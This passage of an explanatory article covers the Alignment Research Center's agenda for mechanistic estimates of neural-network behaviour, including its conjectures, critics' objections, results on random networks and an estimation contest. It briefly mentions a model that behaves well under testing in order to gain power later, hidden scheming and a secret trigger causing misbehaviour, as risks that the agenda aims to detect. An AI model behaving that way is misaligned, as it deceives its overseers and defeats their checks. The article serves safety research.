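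Comparing the total with the amount of optimisation may help somewhat. A broader class adds bits to the explanation, but it also adds bits to the optimisation needed to pick out the network, so the two changes may partly cancel. A judge would still not know which class to use, and ARC does not appear to have published a solution. ARC has come to rely more on another measure of quality, an estimate's error for a given amount of computation, which it finds easier to work with.

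In the 2026 overview, a researcher at ARC comes closest to a new approach and suggests describing a network's structure through compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A related quantity, sophistication, separates the string's pattern from its noise. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string looks like a random member. For the circuit, that set could be all the circuits built on Hilton's plan.

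If the reference class were a set of this kind, Alice could still choose a class that made her explanation look complete, but the length of the program that specifies the class would count against her explanation. The measure would still be somewhat arbitrary, because a program's length depends on the programming language. Neither quantity is computable unless one limits how long the programs may run.

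Running time also affects whether a description is useful. The ARC researcher gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without data from human games. In principle, a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determines every weight in the network. But running that program means repeating all of the training. He suggests that an explanation might instead be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. He calls many of the ideas in this part of ARC's agenda "half-baked", and says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

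## Obtaining the argument from a trained network

Hilton could explain his always-TRUE circuit in 23 bits because he had built it himself. Nobody designs the weights of a trained network, so a debater has to find an explanation without that knowledge. This is possible only if a reasonably short explanation exists and someone can find it without using vastly more computation than the training took.

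### Why ARC expects short explanations to exist

ARC's confidence comes from a principle Gowers proposed in his article on unproved statements. He suggested that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, mathematicians expect each digit to make up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, although nobody has proved it. If the digit 3 turned out to make up 11%, they would expect someone to be able to explain why.

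ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), a post by Eric Neyman, gives a real example. Primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for this, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved.

The principle has little content unless the reason has to be short. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) illustrates this with Goldbach's conjecture. If some even number n were not a sum of two primes, one could prove this by checking, for every prime p below n, that n − p is not prime. But if n had a hundred digits, the proof would have more than 10^96 steps. The paper therefore considers a version of the principle in which every outrageous coincidence has a reasonably efficient proof. ARC asks only for a short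 heuristic argument, which can exist even when no proof is known, as with the twin prime conjecture.

Applying the principle also requires deciding which coincidences are outrageous. Hilton proposes judging this by how many bits it takes to specify the coincidence. Ten bits can specify 1,024 different possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten should happen by luck. The principle implies that there is a reason for such coincidences only if they happen much more often than that.

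The best candidate for a counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture, which a researcher raised in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critical series of posts he wrote after leaving ARC in January 2025. The conjecture is that for every n that is a multiple of four, there is an n-by-n grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but he and his colleagues at ARC could not find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore has to hold that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation nobody has found. He calls this an awkward belief to build an alignment agenda on.

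### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

Neyman turned the principle into a mathematical conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate is one-to-one, so different inputs always produce different outputs. The circuits in the conjecture take and return 3n bits. A random one has n² layers of n gates, and each gate applies a random one-to-one function to three random wires. There are 40,320 such functions.

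The unlikely property, P, is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand such cases. The chance that there are none is about e^−1024, or one in 10^445. For general n, it is about e^(−2ⁿ).

This calculation treats a random circuit as a random shuffling of all possible inputs. The real chance is higher because some very simple circuits have the property. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit has it, but for an obvious reason, since it turns final zeros into final ones.

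The conjecture is that there is a verification algorithm V, running in polynomial time, that reads a circuit C and an advice string π and behaves as follows:

1. For every C that has property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

If this is true, then for every circuit with the property, some short string will lead V to accept that the circuit plausibly has it, and for nearly all ordinary circuits no string will. ARC thinks the string probably never has to be much longer than a description of the circuit.

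ARC arrived at this version after two easier ones failed. The first used circuits that always output 1, like Hilton's. But V could ignore the advice, run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if it got 1 every time. Also, many deep random circuits give the same output whatever the input, so there would be no coincidence to explain. The second version used circuits that turn 2n bits into n bits and never output all zeros. Sampling no longer works there, because an all-zero output can be too rare to find. But deep random circuits of this kind still don't behave like random functions, whereas reversible ones are thought to.

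V is more lenient than a proof verifier, since it may accept a circuit that lacks the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible structure. Whether an input violates P then depends only on the scrambled bits. Of the 2ⁿ settings of those bits that end in n zeros, we would expect about one to produce an output that also ends in n zeros, so the circuit has roughly a 37% chance of having the property. V must accept the circuits that have it, even though they have it by chance and their only discernible structure is that the first n bits are unchanged. ARC concludes that this observation must be enough to make V accept, even though most circuits of this kind lack the property. An accepted argument is therefore evidence for the claim but does not prove it.

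This leniency makes the conjecture plausible. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean that every logic puzzle without a solution has a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false.

### What a proof or a refutation would mean

A working V would check heuristic arguments about one property of one kind of circuit, and ARC would regard it as a step towards a general checker. But the conjecture doesn't require the advice π to describe the circuit's structure in any natural way, and ARC thinks an unsatisfying reason is more likely to make the conjecture true than false. The conjecture also doesn't include a method for finding π.

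The Alignment Project lists proving the conjecture among the problems it would like to fund. ARC suspects that nobody can prove it, even if it is true, because a proof would have to rule out circuits that have the property by luck, however unlikely they are. It expects that the conjecture can't be proved or disproved from the usual axioms of mathematics. Finding a particular V that probably works seems more realistic to ARC than proving that it works.

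A refutation would show that any feasible verifier either misses some circuits that have the property or accepts too many random ones. Someone could then correctly believe something about a circuit but have no short argument for it that an efficient judge could safely accept. ARC says this might lead it to give up on explaining neural networks and change direction. The harm to debate would be less certain, because the circuits on which verifiers fail might look nothing like trained networks.

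*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a follow-up post, shows that under an extra assumption the conjecture implies a much stronger version of itself. It converts each circuit C into a second circuit that lacks property P exactly when C lacks P and V wrongly accepts it. Running V on the second circuit as well catches some of these mistakes and never rejects a circuit that has P. The extra assumption is that each repetition catches at least some fixed fraction of the remaining mistakes. If V wrongly accepts 1% of the circuits that lack P and the fraction is a tenth, 22 repetitions bring the error rate to just under 0.1%.

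The verifier's running time may grow exponentially as the permitted error rate falls, so the result does not imply NP = coNP. Still, the post's author is inclined to think the original conjecture is false. A proof that it is false is unlikely soon, because it would also show that P ≠ NP, a long-standing open problem.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of the conjecture. According to the forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC formulated it in 2023 and had not worked on it directly for some time, although ARC's confidence in the whole agenda depends partly on the conjecture.

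### The matching sampling principle

ARC has since concentrated on a conjecture about estimates, which is closer to what a judge needs. Under the matching sampling principle, an estimate should be as good as one obtained by running the network on random inputs for the same length of time.

In its first version, the principle is that for every network architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every setting θ of the network's parameters there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ. Given θ, π and a tolerance ε, the estimator has to meet three requirements:

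1. Its run time is at most a constant multiple of 1/ε² times the time needed to run the network once.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output over random inputs.
3. It is mechanistic.

If ε is 0.01, for example, G can take about as long as running the network 10,000 times, and its squared error must be no larger than that expected from averaging 10,000 random outputs. ARC has no formal definition of the third requirement, so the principle is not yet a fully mathematical statement.

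A mechanistic method may not be able to keep up with sampling, which works without understanding how the network works. ARC considers a circuit with 100 input bits, for which a simple heuristic argument gives an average output of 0.5. The true average is 0.49, and the difference is too large to be chance. About 10,000 samples would reveal it.

One possible cause is that different gates reuse the same inputs. The explanation can include this fact, and G can correct its estimate without running the circuit. Another is that only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit outputs 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then states only that ten bits matter, and G tries the combinations itself. If it has time for only 512, it counts the rest as half 1s and half 0s. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. The improvement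 is modest, which is why, for the general case, ARC claims only that a mechanistic estimate can match sampling.

### Preventing the explanation from stating the answer

The first version of the principle is too easy to satisfy because the explanation, which is supposed to describe the network's structure, can just contain the network's average output. G could then meet the requirements on time and error by copying out that number, without using any information about the structure.

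ARC's repair is to give the network two inputs, a context c and a random input x. G has to estimate the average output over x for a context drawn at random, and π cannot depend on which context comes up. The second requirement becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))],

where E_c and E_x are averages over random contexts and random inputs. If contexts are 100 bits long, there are about 10^30 different answers, far too many for an explanation no longer than the network to list.

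In chess, c could be a starting position and x the random choices that two programs make as they play from it. G would have to estimate how often White wins from a random position. An explanation of how the programs handle different kinds of position would help G do this, but one that stated White's overall win rate would not help much.

The estimator G only has to be accurate on average over contexts. ARC could not require accuracy in every context, because the context c might encode an arbitrary computer program, and G would have to predict that program's behaviour without an explanation of it. The average-case requirement leaves a dishonest debater free to choose a position on which G is badly wrong.

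### Rare failures

The squared-error requirement is also very weak for rare events. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* illustrates this with a lock that only one combination opens. Guessing that a random combination never works gives a tiny squared error, although the guess takes no work and rests on no evidence.

The same is true of ARC's catastrophe detector with three independent one-in-a-million conditions. Estimating the conditions separately takes about 3 million runs, while direct sampling takes about 10^18. With 3 million runs, the principle allows a squared error of about 3 × 10^−25. An estimate of zero has a squared error of 10^−36, so it passes. A judge can't tell from an estimator's passing whether the chance of failure is 10^−18 or 10^−12, because zero would pass in both cases.

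To give the useful answer, G needs an explanation showing that the detector reports a catastrophe only when all three conditions hold, and that the conditions are independent. The first fact depends only on the detector, but the second also depends on the model and its inputs. If the explanation also covered how each condition arises, G might need even fewer than 3 million runs.

ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator good enough to match sampling on every network will far outperform sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. That seems reasonable given examples like this one, but it is a further conjecture and does not follow from the principle.

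### Building the explanation during training

A debater has to find an explanation before submitting it, so it is not enough that one exists. ARC's second version of the principle, "train and explain," addresses this. It treats training as an algorithm T that turns random bits into network parameters. The bits determine the initial weights and the order of the training data. ARC conjectures that for every T there is an explaining algorithm E that uses the same bits to produce an explanation in at most a constant multiple of T's running time. G then has to be as accurate as sampling, on average over the random bits and the contexts.

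E would follow the training as it happened and add to the explanation whenever the network acquired new structure. If this took as long as the training, developing the network would cost twice as much. ARC would consider that a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

ARC has argued for this idea since late 2022, when it published *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*. The argument starts from the hope that an explanation has no more parameters than the network. If training simply tried random networks until one worked, a random search for an explanation of that size would take no longer. If training made small random changes and kept those that helped, each change to the network would need only an equally small change to the explanation. Gradient descent, the method developers use, is harder to analyse, but ARC thought it plausible that the argument would apply to it too.

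The same post explains that the hope about size is false in general. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down. Some correlations between cells arise from gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, and an explanation might have to describe a pattern of 250 cells, which is more information than the rules contain. But such a pattern can affect the statistics only if it often emerges from random starting positions, so someone who simulates as many random cells as the model does should find it too. ARC suggested that finding an explanation might take no more computation than finding the network plus running it. It had no strong argument for this and no clear counterexample.

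*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the 2026 overview, gives a stronger reason to watch the training. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn more from its code than from its outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying the finished network would not reveal how it works, but someone who had followed the training could still know.

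He applies this to the kind of knowledge that causes trouble in debate. A network learning Go might pick up a rule of thumb to concentrate on certain kinds of moves on certain kinds of boards. He thinks it would be completely infeasible to extract all such rules from a finished model, but that one could probably record each rule in the explanation as the model learns it.

The approach has a practical weakness when a company builds its new system on a network it trained years earlier, because nobody can go back and watch the original training. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a former ARC researcher, says this might be fatal to the plan, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new network from scratch.

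In 2025, ARC was working on a case simple enough to study in full. The network has one very wide hidden layer with random incoming weights, and training adjusts only the outgoing weights. The explanation consists of tables of coefficients for a polynomial that approximates what the network computes before its final step. ARC showed that, for moderate levels of accuracy, the explanation has enough room for all the tables it needs, and believed that E could learn them as the network trains. Turning the tables into an estimate requires summing an infinite series, and ARC had only partly worked out how to do that efficiently.

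In train and explain, G can trust the explanation because E observed the training, but a judge can't assume that a debater who supplies an explanation did. ARC looked at a version in which G does not have to trust the explanation, but G would then need extra time proportional to the size of the network. For a network with a billion parameters, G would take at least a billion times as long, which ARC does not expect to be feasible.

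### ARC's plan in 2026

The 2026 overview sets out the full procedure that ARC hopes to use on a powerful AI system. Its steps are at very different stages:

1. Monitor the training and detect structure as it enters the weights. ARC has no catalogue of the kinds of structure that can occur.
2. Convert the structure into advice that makes an estimator more accurate. ARC's best guess is that the advice should be some form of compression.
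3. Combine the estimator with a description of the inputs, and estimate a quantity such as the probability of a catastrophic failure. ARC has estimators that beat sampling on wide networks with random weights, but has done little concrete work on real inputs.
4. Train the system to make that estimate acceptably small. Wu and colleagues have trained a small network on mechanistic estimates of its error, without a safety-relevant goal.

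In 2025, ARC outlined how compression might work. It treats the network's parameters as a program, and calls a program efficiently compressible if a much shorter one can quickly reconstruct it. The first task is to build an estimator that works without any explanation on every program that isn't efficiently compressible. For an efficiently compressible program, the explanation is the shorter program. G checks that the shorter program reconstructs the original, then applies the first estimator to the shorter program.

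The reasoning is that any structure that could mislead the estimator should also let the program be compressed further, so a fully compressed program should contain nothing that misleads the estimator. This would suit a debate, because G can check the reconstruction for itself. But it is unclear whether E could learn the compression during training, and nobody has built the first estimator.

### Facts that have no further explanation

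*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* accepts that a plan like this is worth having but argues that its central step will probably fail. The author worries most that much of what a network learns has no explanation inside the network. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training data. The full reason involves an election and the events that led to it, but none of this can be recovered from the weights, which hold the association only as a brute fact.

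An explanation therefore has to include some facts without explaining them, but not too many. If a system behaves well whenever someone tests it, and the explanation records this as one more pattern from the training data, it would miss the possibility that the system behaves well in order to gain power later. The author knew of no way to distinguish the facts that can be left unexplained from those that need an explanation.

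A learned judgment raises the same difficulty. A debater might say "positions like this usually favour White" without explaining why, which would leave the judge with the unsupported assertion that heuristic arguments were meant to replace.

In the comments, a member of ARC first defended a more limited goal, a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. The author replied that even this theory would have to deal with brute facts. After talking to others, the ARC member agreed that no realistic use could avoid the problem, since any system worth worrying about learns from real data, but still expected the problem to be easier to solve once there was a formal notion of explanation.

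Another reply was that training already solves a similar problem. Gradient descent memorises that "Obama" follows "Barack" but finds a general rule for falling fruit, and nobody tells it which to do. A good way of scoring explanations might likewise treat a fact as brute only if the network memorises it. A sceptical commenter pointed out that the two tasks differ. Training keeps whatever improves performance, but the explanation has to account for hidden scheming even when doing so makes the network's performance no easier to explain, and without spending effort on countless irrelevant details.

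### Deciding what to explain

The second objection concerns this limited effort, which ARC calls capacity allocation. Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned a theory connecting them. An explanation that derived both from gravity would be better by most standards. But a search that rewards such connections might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's physics, which the network never learned, before it reached anything to do with deception.

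ARC usually answered that the explanation needs to contain only as much knowledge as the network does. The author never understood how this fits with the aim of explaining what the network achieves. If a network solves problems by running code in a Python interpreter, its success depends on how the interpreter works, and the weights may contain very little information about that.

The researchers also considered starting from a catastrophe detector and explaining only the parts of the network that affect its output. The author thought this might make the problem easier in theory, but said that ARC had no plan for tracing the output back through the detector. ARC itself had listed capacity allocation as an unsolved subproblem, along with the risk that searching for an explanation would systematically bias the estimate.

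In a later comment on the post, someone writing from ARC's side said that ARC had no clear view of the matter in 2025, that its plan has since become much more concrete, and that the plan no longer seems to need anything like capacity allocation. If so, one of the main objections applies to a plan that ARC has abandoned. To show that the new plan works without capacity allocation, ARC would need to explain a network trained on real data, which it has not done.

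### The missing search method

The remaining objection is that nobody has demonstrated a general method for finding these explanations. ARC hardly disputes this. In 2022 it called the search the natural candidate for the main technical risk in its plan. The 2026 overview says that continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag."

People who know the work well disagree about its chances. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* puts the ambitious version's chance of success at about zero, and reports that researchers at ARC usually put it at 10–20%. According to *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director plans to spend six months mainly on techniques for finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect and correct misalignment, and is excited about the prospects.

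While the former researcher was at ARC, it was trying to explain small networks trained to find the second-largest number in a list. The task and the inputs both have exact definitions, so an explanation doesn't have to account for brute facts about the world. Explaining that one task would impress him, but he would want to look at the details before changing his mind. He would be more hopeful that a single method could work on realistic systems if it explained several networks performing different tasks of this kind.

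## How accurate the estimates are on small networks

Nobody can yet explain a network trained on real data, so researchers have tested heuristic estimates on networks small enough to compute the right answer by brute force. They usually compare the estimates with random sampling, also called Monte Carlo sampling. The expected squared error of sampling after N runs is the variance of the output divided by N, whatever the network's internal structure. A heuristic estimate is more efficient only if it reaches the same error with less computation.

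### Proofs and estimates for a small transformer

An early test compared heuristic estimates with formal proofs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick out the largest of K numbers. They wrote 102 computer-assisted strategies for proving lower bounds on the models' accuracy and tried them on models from 151 random seeds, with four values of K.

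The longest proof runs the network on every possible input and gives its exact accuracy. The shortest proves only that the accuracy is at least 0%. The proofs in between use the network's structure to avoid checking every case. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. But the best available bound still got looser as the proofs got shorter.

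ARC, which supported the work, blames the worst-case reasoning that a proof requires. Suppose 100 small errors affect the network's score for an answer, each between −0.01 and 0.01. A proof that uses no other information about them has to allow for a total error of 1. If the errors are unrelated and evenly spread over that range, their total is typically about 0.06. Gross and colleagues said that a key challenge for their approach was how such structureless errors compound.

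Gabriel Wu, who later introduced deduction-projection estimators, wrote a heuristic explanation of the same model while visiting ARC. It roughly follows one of the proofs but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reported that the resulting estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds. Unlike a proved bound, which the true accuracy can't fall below, an estimate can be too high or too low.

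In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton then compared two kinds of method on small transformer language models. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for having oversampled those inputs. Activation extrapolation fits a simple distribution to numbers inside the network and uses its tail to estimate the probability of the rare output. For example, if an output occurs only when one of these numbers exceeds 5, and its distribution over a few thousand runs looks like a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the estimate is about 1 in 3.5 million.

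Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both beat plain sampling, but importance sampling did better. This was a poor result for heuristic arguments, because activation extrapolation is the more mechanistic method. However, importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the output, which may be infeasible if only a secret trigger produces it.

### How cumulants pass through a network

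ARC's strongest results so far are for wide networks with random weights. Wu and colleagues studied MLPs with n neurons in every layer. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the results for each neuron, and applies an activation function such as ReLU. The weights come from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard way to initialise a network before training. The inputs are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

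The algorithm takes the weights of one particular network and estimates that network's average output over all inputs. Much of the theory of random networks instead studies averages over the choice of weights. Here that average is 0 for every output, because the final layer's weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so it gives no information about any particular network.

The method is cumulant propagation, applied layer by layer instead of gate by gate. Multiplying by the weights is the easy step. If a neuron receives the sum of w₁x₁, w₂x₂ and so on, its mean is the same sum with each x replaced by its mean. The covariance of two neurons y and z is

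Cov(y, z) = Σ wᵢ vⱼ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where the sum covers every pair of incoming numbers, w stands for the weights into y, and v for the weights into z. For instance, if x₁ and x₂ are unrelated and each has variance 1, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − 0.5x₂ have a covariance of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Higher cumulants follow the same pattern. This step adds no error of its own, but it takes on the order of nᵏ⁺¹ operations for relations among k neurons.

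Each neuron in a wide random network adds up many numbers with random weights, so by the central limit theorem its total roughly follows a bell curve. All cumulants of a bell curve beyond the mean and variance are 0, so the network's higher cumulants are small and the estimator can drop those above some order K.

The activation function is harder. The estimator fits a bell curve to each neuron and expands the activation function in Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials suited to averages over bell curves. If two neurons each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is r, the covariance after ReLU is

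r/4 + r²/(4π) + smaller terms,

assuming that the pair has a joint normal distribution. When r is 0.1, the first term gives 0.025 and the true value is about 0.0258. Two different neurons typically have a covariance of around 1/√n, or 0.06 in a network 256 neurons wide, so the first term is usually good enough.

The first term alone isn't accurate enough for the covariance of a neuron with itself, which is its variance. In that case r is 1, and the first term gives 0.25 while the true value is 0.34. Making the network wider doesn't reduce this error. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate the variances separately, using one-dimensional integrals that are exact for the fitted bell curve. They treat higher cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once in a similar way.

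The second adjustment is that, for odd values of K, the estimator also tracks one number that summarises the next order up. When K is 1, for example, it tracks every neuron's mean and the average variance across the layer. The variance matters because a neuron's mean after ReLU depends on how widely its input varies.

Wu and colleagues found that without these two adjustments, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider, and the method could no longer compete with sampling. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the researchers discovered these details only because their goal was to outperform sampling.

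### What the theorems guarantee

For a fixed number of layers, the basic algorithm's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows, and its running time grows in proportion to nᴷ⁺¹. To reach a squared error of ε², the algorithm uses the smallest K for which 1/nᴷ is at most ε². Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach the same error, and each run takes about n² operations, so its total running time is of order n²/ε².

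Wu and colleagues prove in their first theorem that the basic algorithm achieves a squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², the same as sampling. In their second, they prove that when ε² is at most of order 1/n², storing the largest table of cumulants in factorised form, as a combination of smaller tables, cuts the time to order n/ε². This is faster than sampling by a factor of order n.

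Both theorems hold the number of layers fixed and let the width grow. The proofs cover polynomial activation functions but not ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe they could extend them. The error is averaged over random weights, so it may be larger for an individual network. The theorems also leave out constant factors, so they give no guarantee for a network of any particular width. At a width of 256 with four hidden layers, for example, tracking means and covariances takes about 470 million operations, roughly as many as running the network 700 times.

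### Results at width 256

Wu and colleagues measured the error on ReLU networks of up to 256 neurons per layer. They took averages over 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) sampled runs as the correct answers, far more runs than any of the algorithms' compute budgets allowed. They averaged the squared error over all the outputs and five sets of random weights. The table compares the best versions of their algorithms with sampling at a width of 256, using the same number of arithmetic operations.

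| Hidden layers | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | The estimate is exact |
| 2 | Squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling's |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times lower, and over 100 times at some budgets |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

On networks with four hidden layers, the algorithms beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. Sampling that spreads its inputs evenly, instead of drawing them independently, improved on plain sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. The results were similar for two other activation functions, GELU and tanh.

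The estimates' main weakness is that they get less accurate as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. Their measurements roughly fit this. Going from four layers to eight would then multiply the error by 8 when K is 3 and by 16 when K is 4, whereas sampling's error doesn't grow with depth. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can even make the estimate worse. Wu and colleagues believe a better algorithm could avoid the loss of accuracy with depth, but they don't have one.

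The comparison also counts arithmetic operations rather than running time, and it leaves out redundant calculations that the researchers' code performs but an efficient program would avoid. ARC says that when measured by running time on graphics processors, the algorithms often do worse than sampling, though they still beat it on networks with two hidden layers. The researchers attribute most of this to inefficient Python code and expect that more programming work would fix it.

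### Rare events and training

To test the algorithm on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a four-layer network with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They ran the algorithm with K set to 3 on 205 random networks, grouped by how rare the event was. They compared it with sampling on a similar budget, which allowed 5,695 runs.

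Sampling fails when the probability is well below 1 in 5,695. It usually finds no cases and estimates 0, and when it does find one, its estimate is far too high. Always guessing 0 gives a smaller squared error than sampling does. The mechanistic estimate had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000. It was more accurate than every alternative until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695, and below that it was no better than guessing 0.

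Wu and colleagues also tried combining the two approaches. In one version, they used sampled runs to estimate the mean and variance of the number being compared with 3, then used a bell curve to estimate the probability. This did better than guessing 0 but worse than the full mechanistic estimate, mostly because it left out the third cumulant, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. Estimating the third cumulant from samples too helped, but cumulant propagation calculated it more accurately.

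This test used an easy kind of rare event, in which a sum of many small contributions happens to be unusually large, so the shape of the whole distribution gives information about its tail. But a hidden trigger that makes a trained network misbehave on one particular phrase might not show up in the low-order cumulants.

The estimates can also guide training. Because the estimated loss changes smoothly with the weights, it is possible to calculate how to adjust the weights to lower it. Wu and colleagues used this to train a student network, eight neurons wide, to imitate a random teacher network sixteen neurons wide. They treated the two as one larger network receiving the same inputs, and used the means, variances and covariances of the two networks' outputs to estimate the average squared difference between them.

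After 256 training steps, the method worked well but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with 36 sampled inputs per step. One likely reason is that the student's weights stop being random as it learns, so the estimator's guarantees no longer apply. Another is that sampling errors differ from step to step and partly cancel, while a biased estimate can push the weights in the same wrong direction every time.

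### Products of random factors

ARC has also studied mathematical problems that resemble random networks but are easier to analyse. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers problems in which the quantity to be estimated is the average of a product of many random factors.

One of these problems is to estimate what share of a sphere (in many dimensions) lies on the chosen side of each of k random planes through its centre. This is the same as asking how often all the neurons in a one-layer ReLU network are active at once. Each plane cuts the sphere in half, so presuming independence gives a share of 1/2ᵏ. But if the chosen sides of two planes face in directions 60 degrees apart, they overlap on a third of the sphere instead of a quarter.

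Another problem is to count the solutions of a random 3-SAT puzzle, a logic puzzle in which each clause names three variables and rules out one of the eight ways to set them. With 20 variables and 40 clauses, assuming that the clauses are independent gives an estimate of 2²⁰ × (7/8)⁴⁰, or about 5,000 solutions. But clauses that share a variable are not independent. If one clause requires that A, B or C be true, and another requires that A, D or E be true, a random setting satisfies both 78.1% of the time, compared with 76.6% under independence. If the second clause instead requires that A be false or that D or E be true, a random setting satisfies both 75% of the time.

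ARC's estimator multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step. Because the distribution of the remaining factors is known, the estimator can keep only the features of the partial product that are most likely to affect the final average. For the planes, this means keeping a low-degree polynomial, with a higher degree when more computing power is available. The calculation is fast enough only when the problem has a lot of symmetry.

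The estimates roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, on both problems. ARC is further behind on permanents of grids filled with random 0s and 1s. Grids of −1s and 1s are much easier because the products that make up such a permanent are uncorrelated and nearly cancel, so 0 is already a very good estimate of the products' average.

ARC later asked whether a mechanistic estimate could always do strictly better than sampling. A sampler's squared error after t runs is proportional to 1/t, so its cumulative squared error grows without limit. The stronger conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always keeps this total finite, which corresponds to a logarithmic speedup. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports estimators that achieve this for several problems, including random logic puzzles like those above.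 It also reports a counterexample that disproves the general conjecture, which an internal OpenAI model found during a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires an estimate to do as well as sampling.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, invited others to improve on the results for random networks. ARC acknowledged in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its methods break down as networks get deeper. Contestants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer. They may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

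According to AIcrowd, an entry's score on each network is its squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget it used, with a minimum multiplier of one half. Lower scores are better. A method that exceeds the budget gets the score for predicting zero everywhere. The organisers changed the networks between rounds:

| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Operations allowed per network |
|---|---|---|---|
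| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 34 billion |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 272 billion |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 trillion |

The budgets in Phases 1 and 2 would each allow about 65,000 sampled runs. In Phase 1, the best-performing methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive. This reduced the depth-to-width ratio, L/n, from 1/8 to 1/64. If the conjectured error of (L/n)ᴷ is right, the change would reduce the relative error of an estimator that tracks means and covariances by a factor of 64.

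The Phase 1 result is evidence against the mechanistic methods contestants had for networks of that depth, but it doesn't show that no mechanistic method can work. When Phase 2 opened, AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries on networks contestants had not seen. Phase 2 submissions were due on 17 October 2026.

Entrants in the competition reported their own results. In Phase 1, skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, ran each network on a fixed, evenly spread set of inputs instead of random ones. The entry scored 4.2 times better than the Monte Carlo reference on 50 public networks. Part of that improvement came from the discount for using less than the full budget, and the raw error was only about 2.7 times lower.

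A Phase 2 entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), combines the two approaches, weighting a form of covariance propagation at 75% and a form of sampling at 25%. It reports a result about a quarter below its baseline on 100 public networks. An average like this can be more accurate than either part when the two tend to be wrong in different ways.

Published entries may not represent the best ones. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey, points out that the score prizes reward contestants for keeping their methods secret. It cites one contestant who checked 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 scored better than their own and that nearly all of those had no public explanation.

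### Networks that have learned something

A judge checking a chess network's verdict faces a harder problem than any of these. The network's weights are not random, since their structure holds its knowledge of chess, and its input positions don't come from a bell curve.

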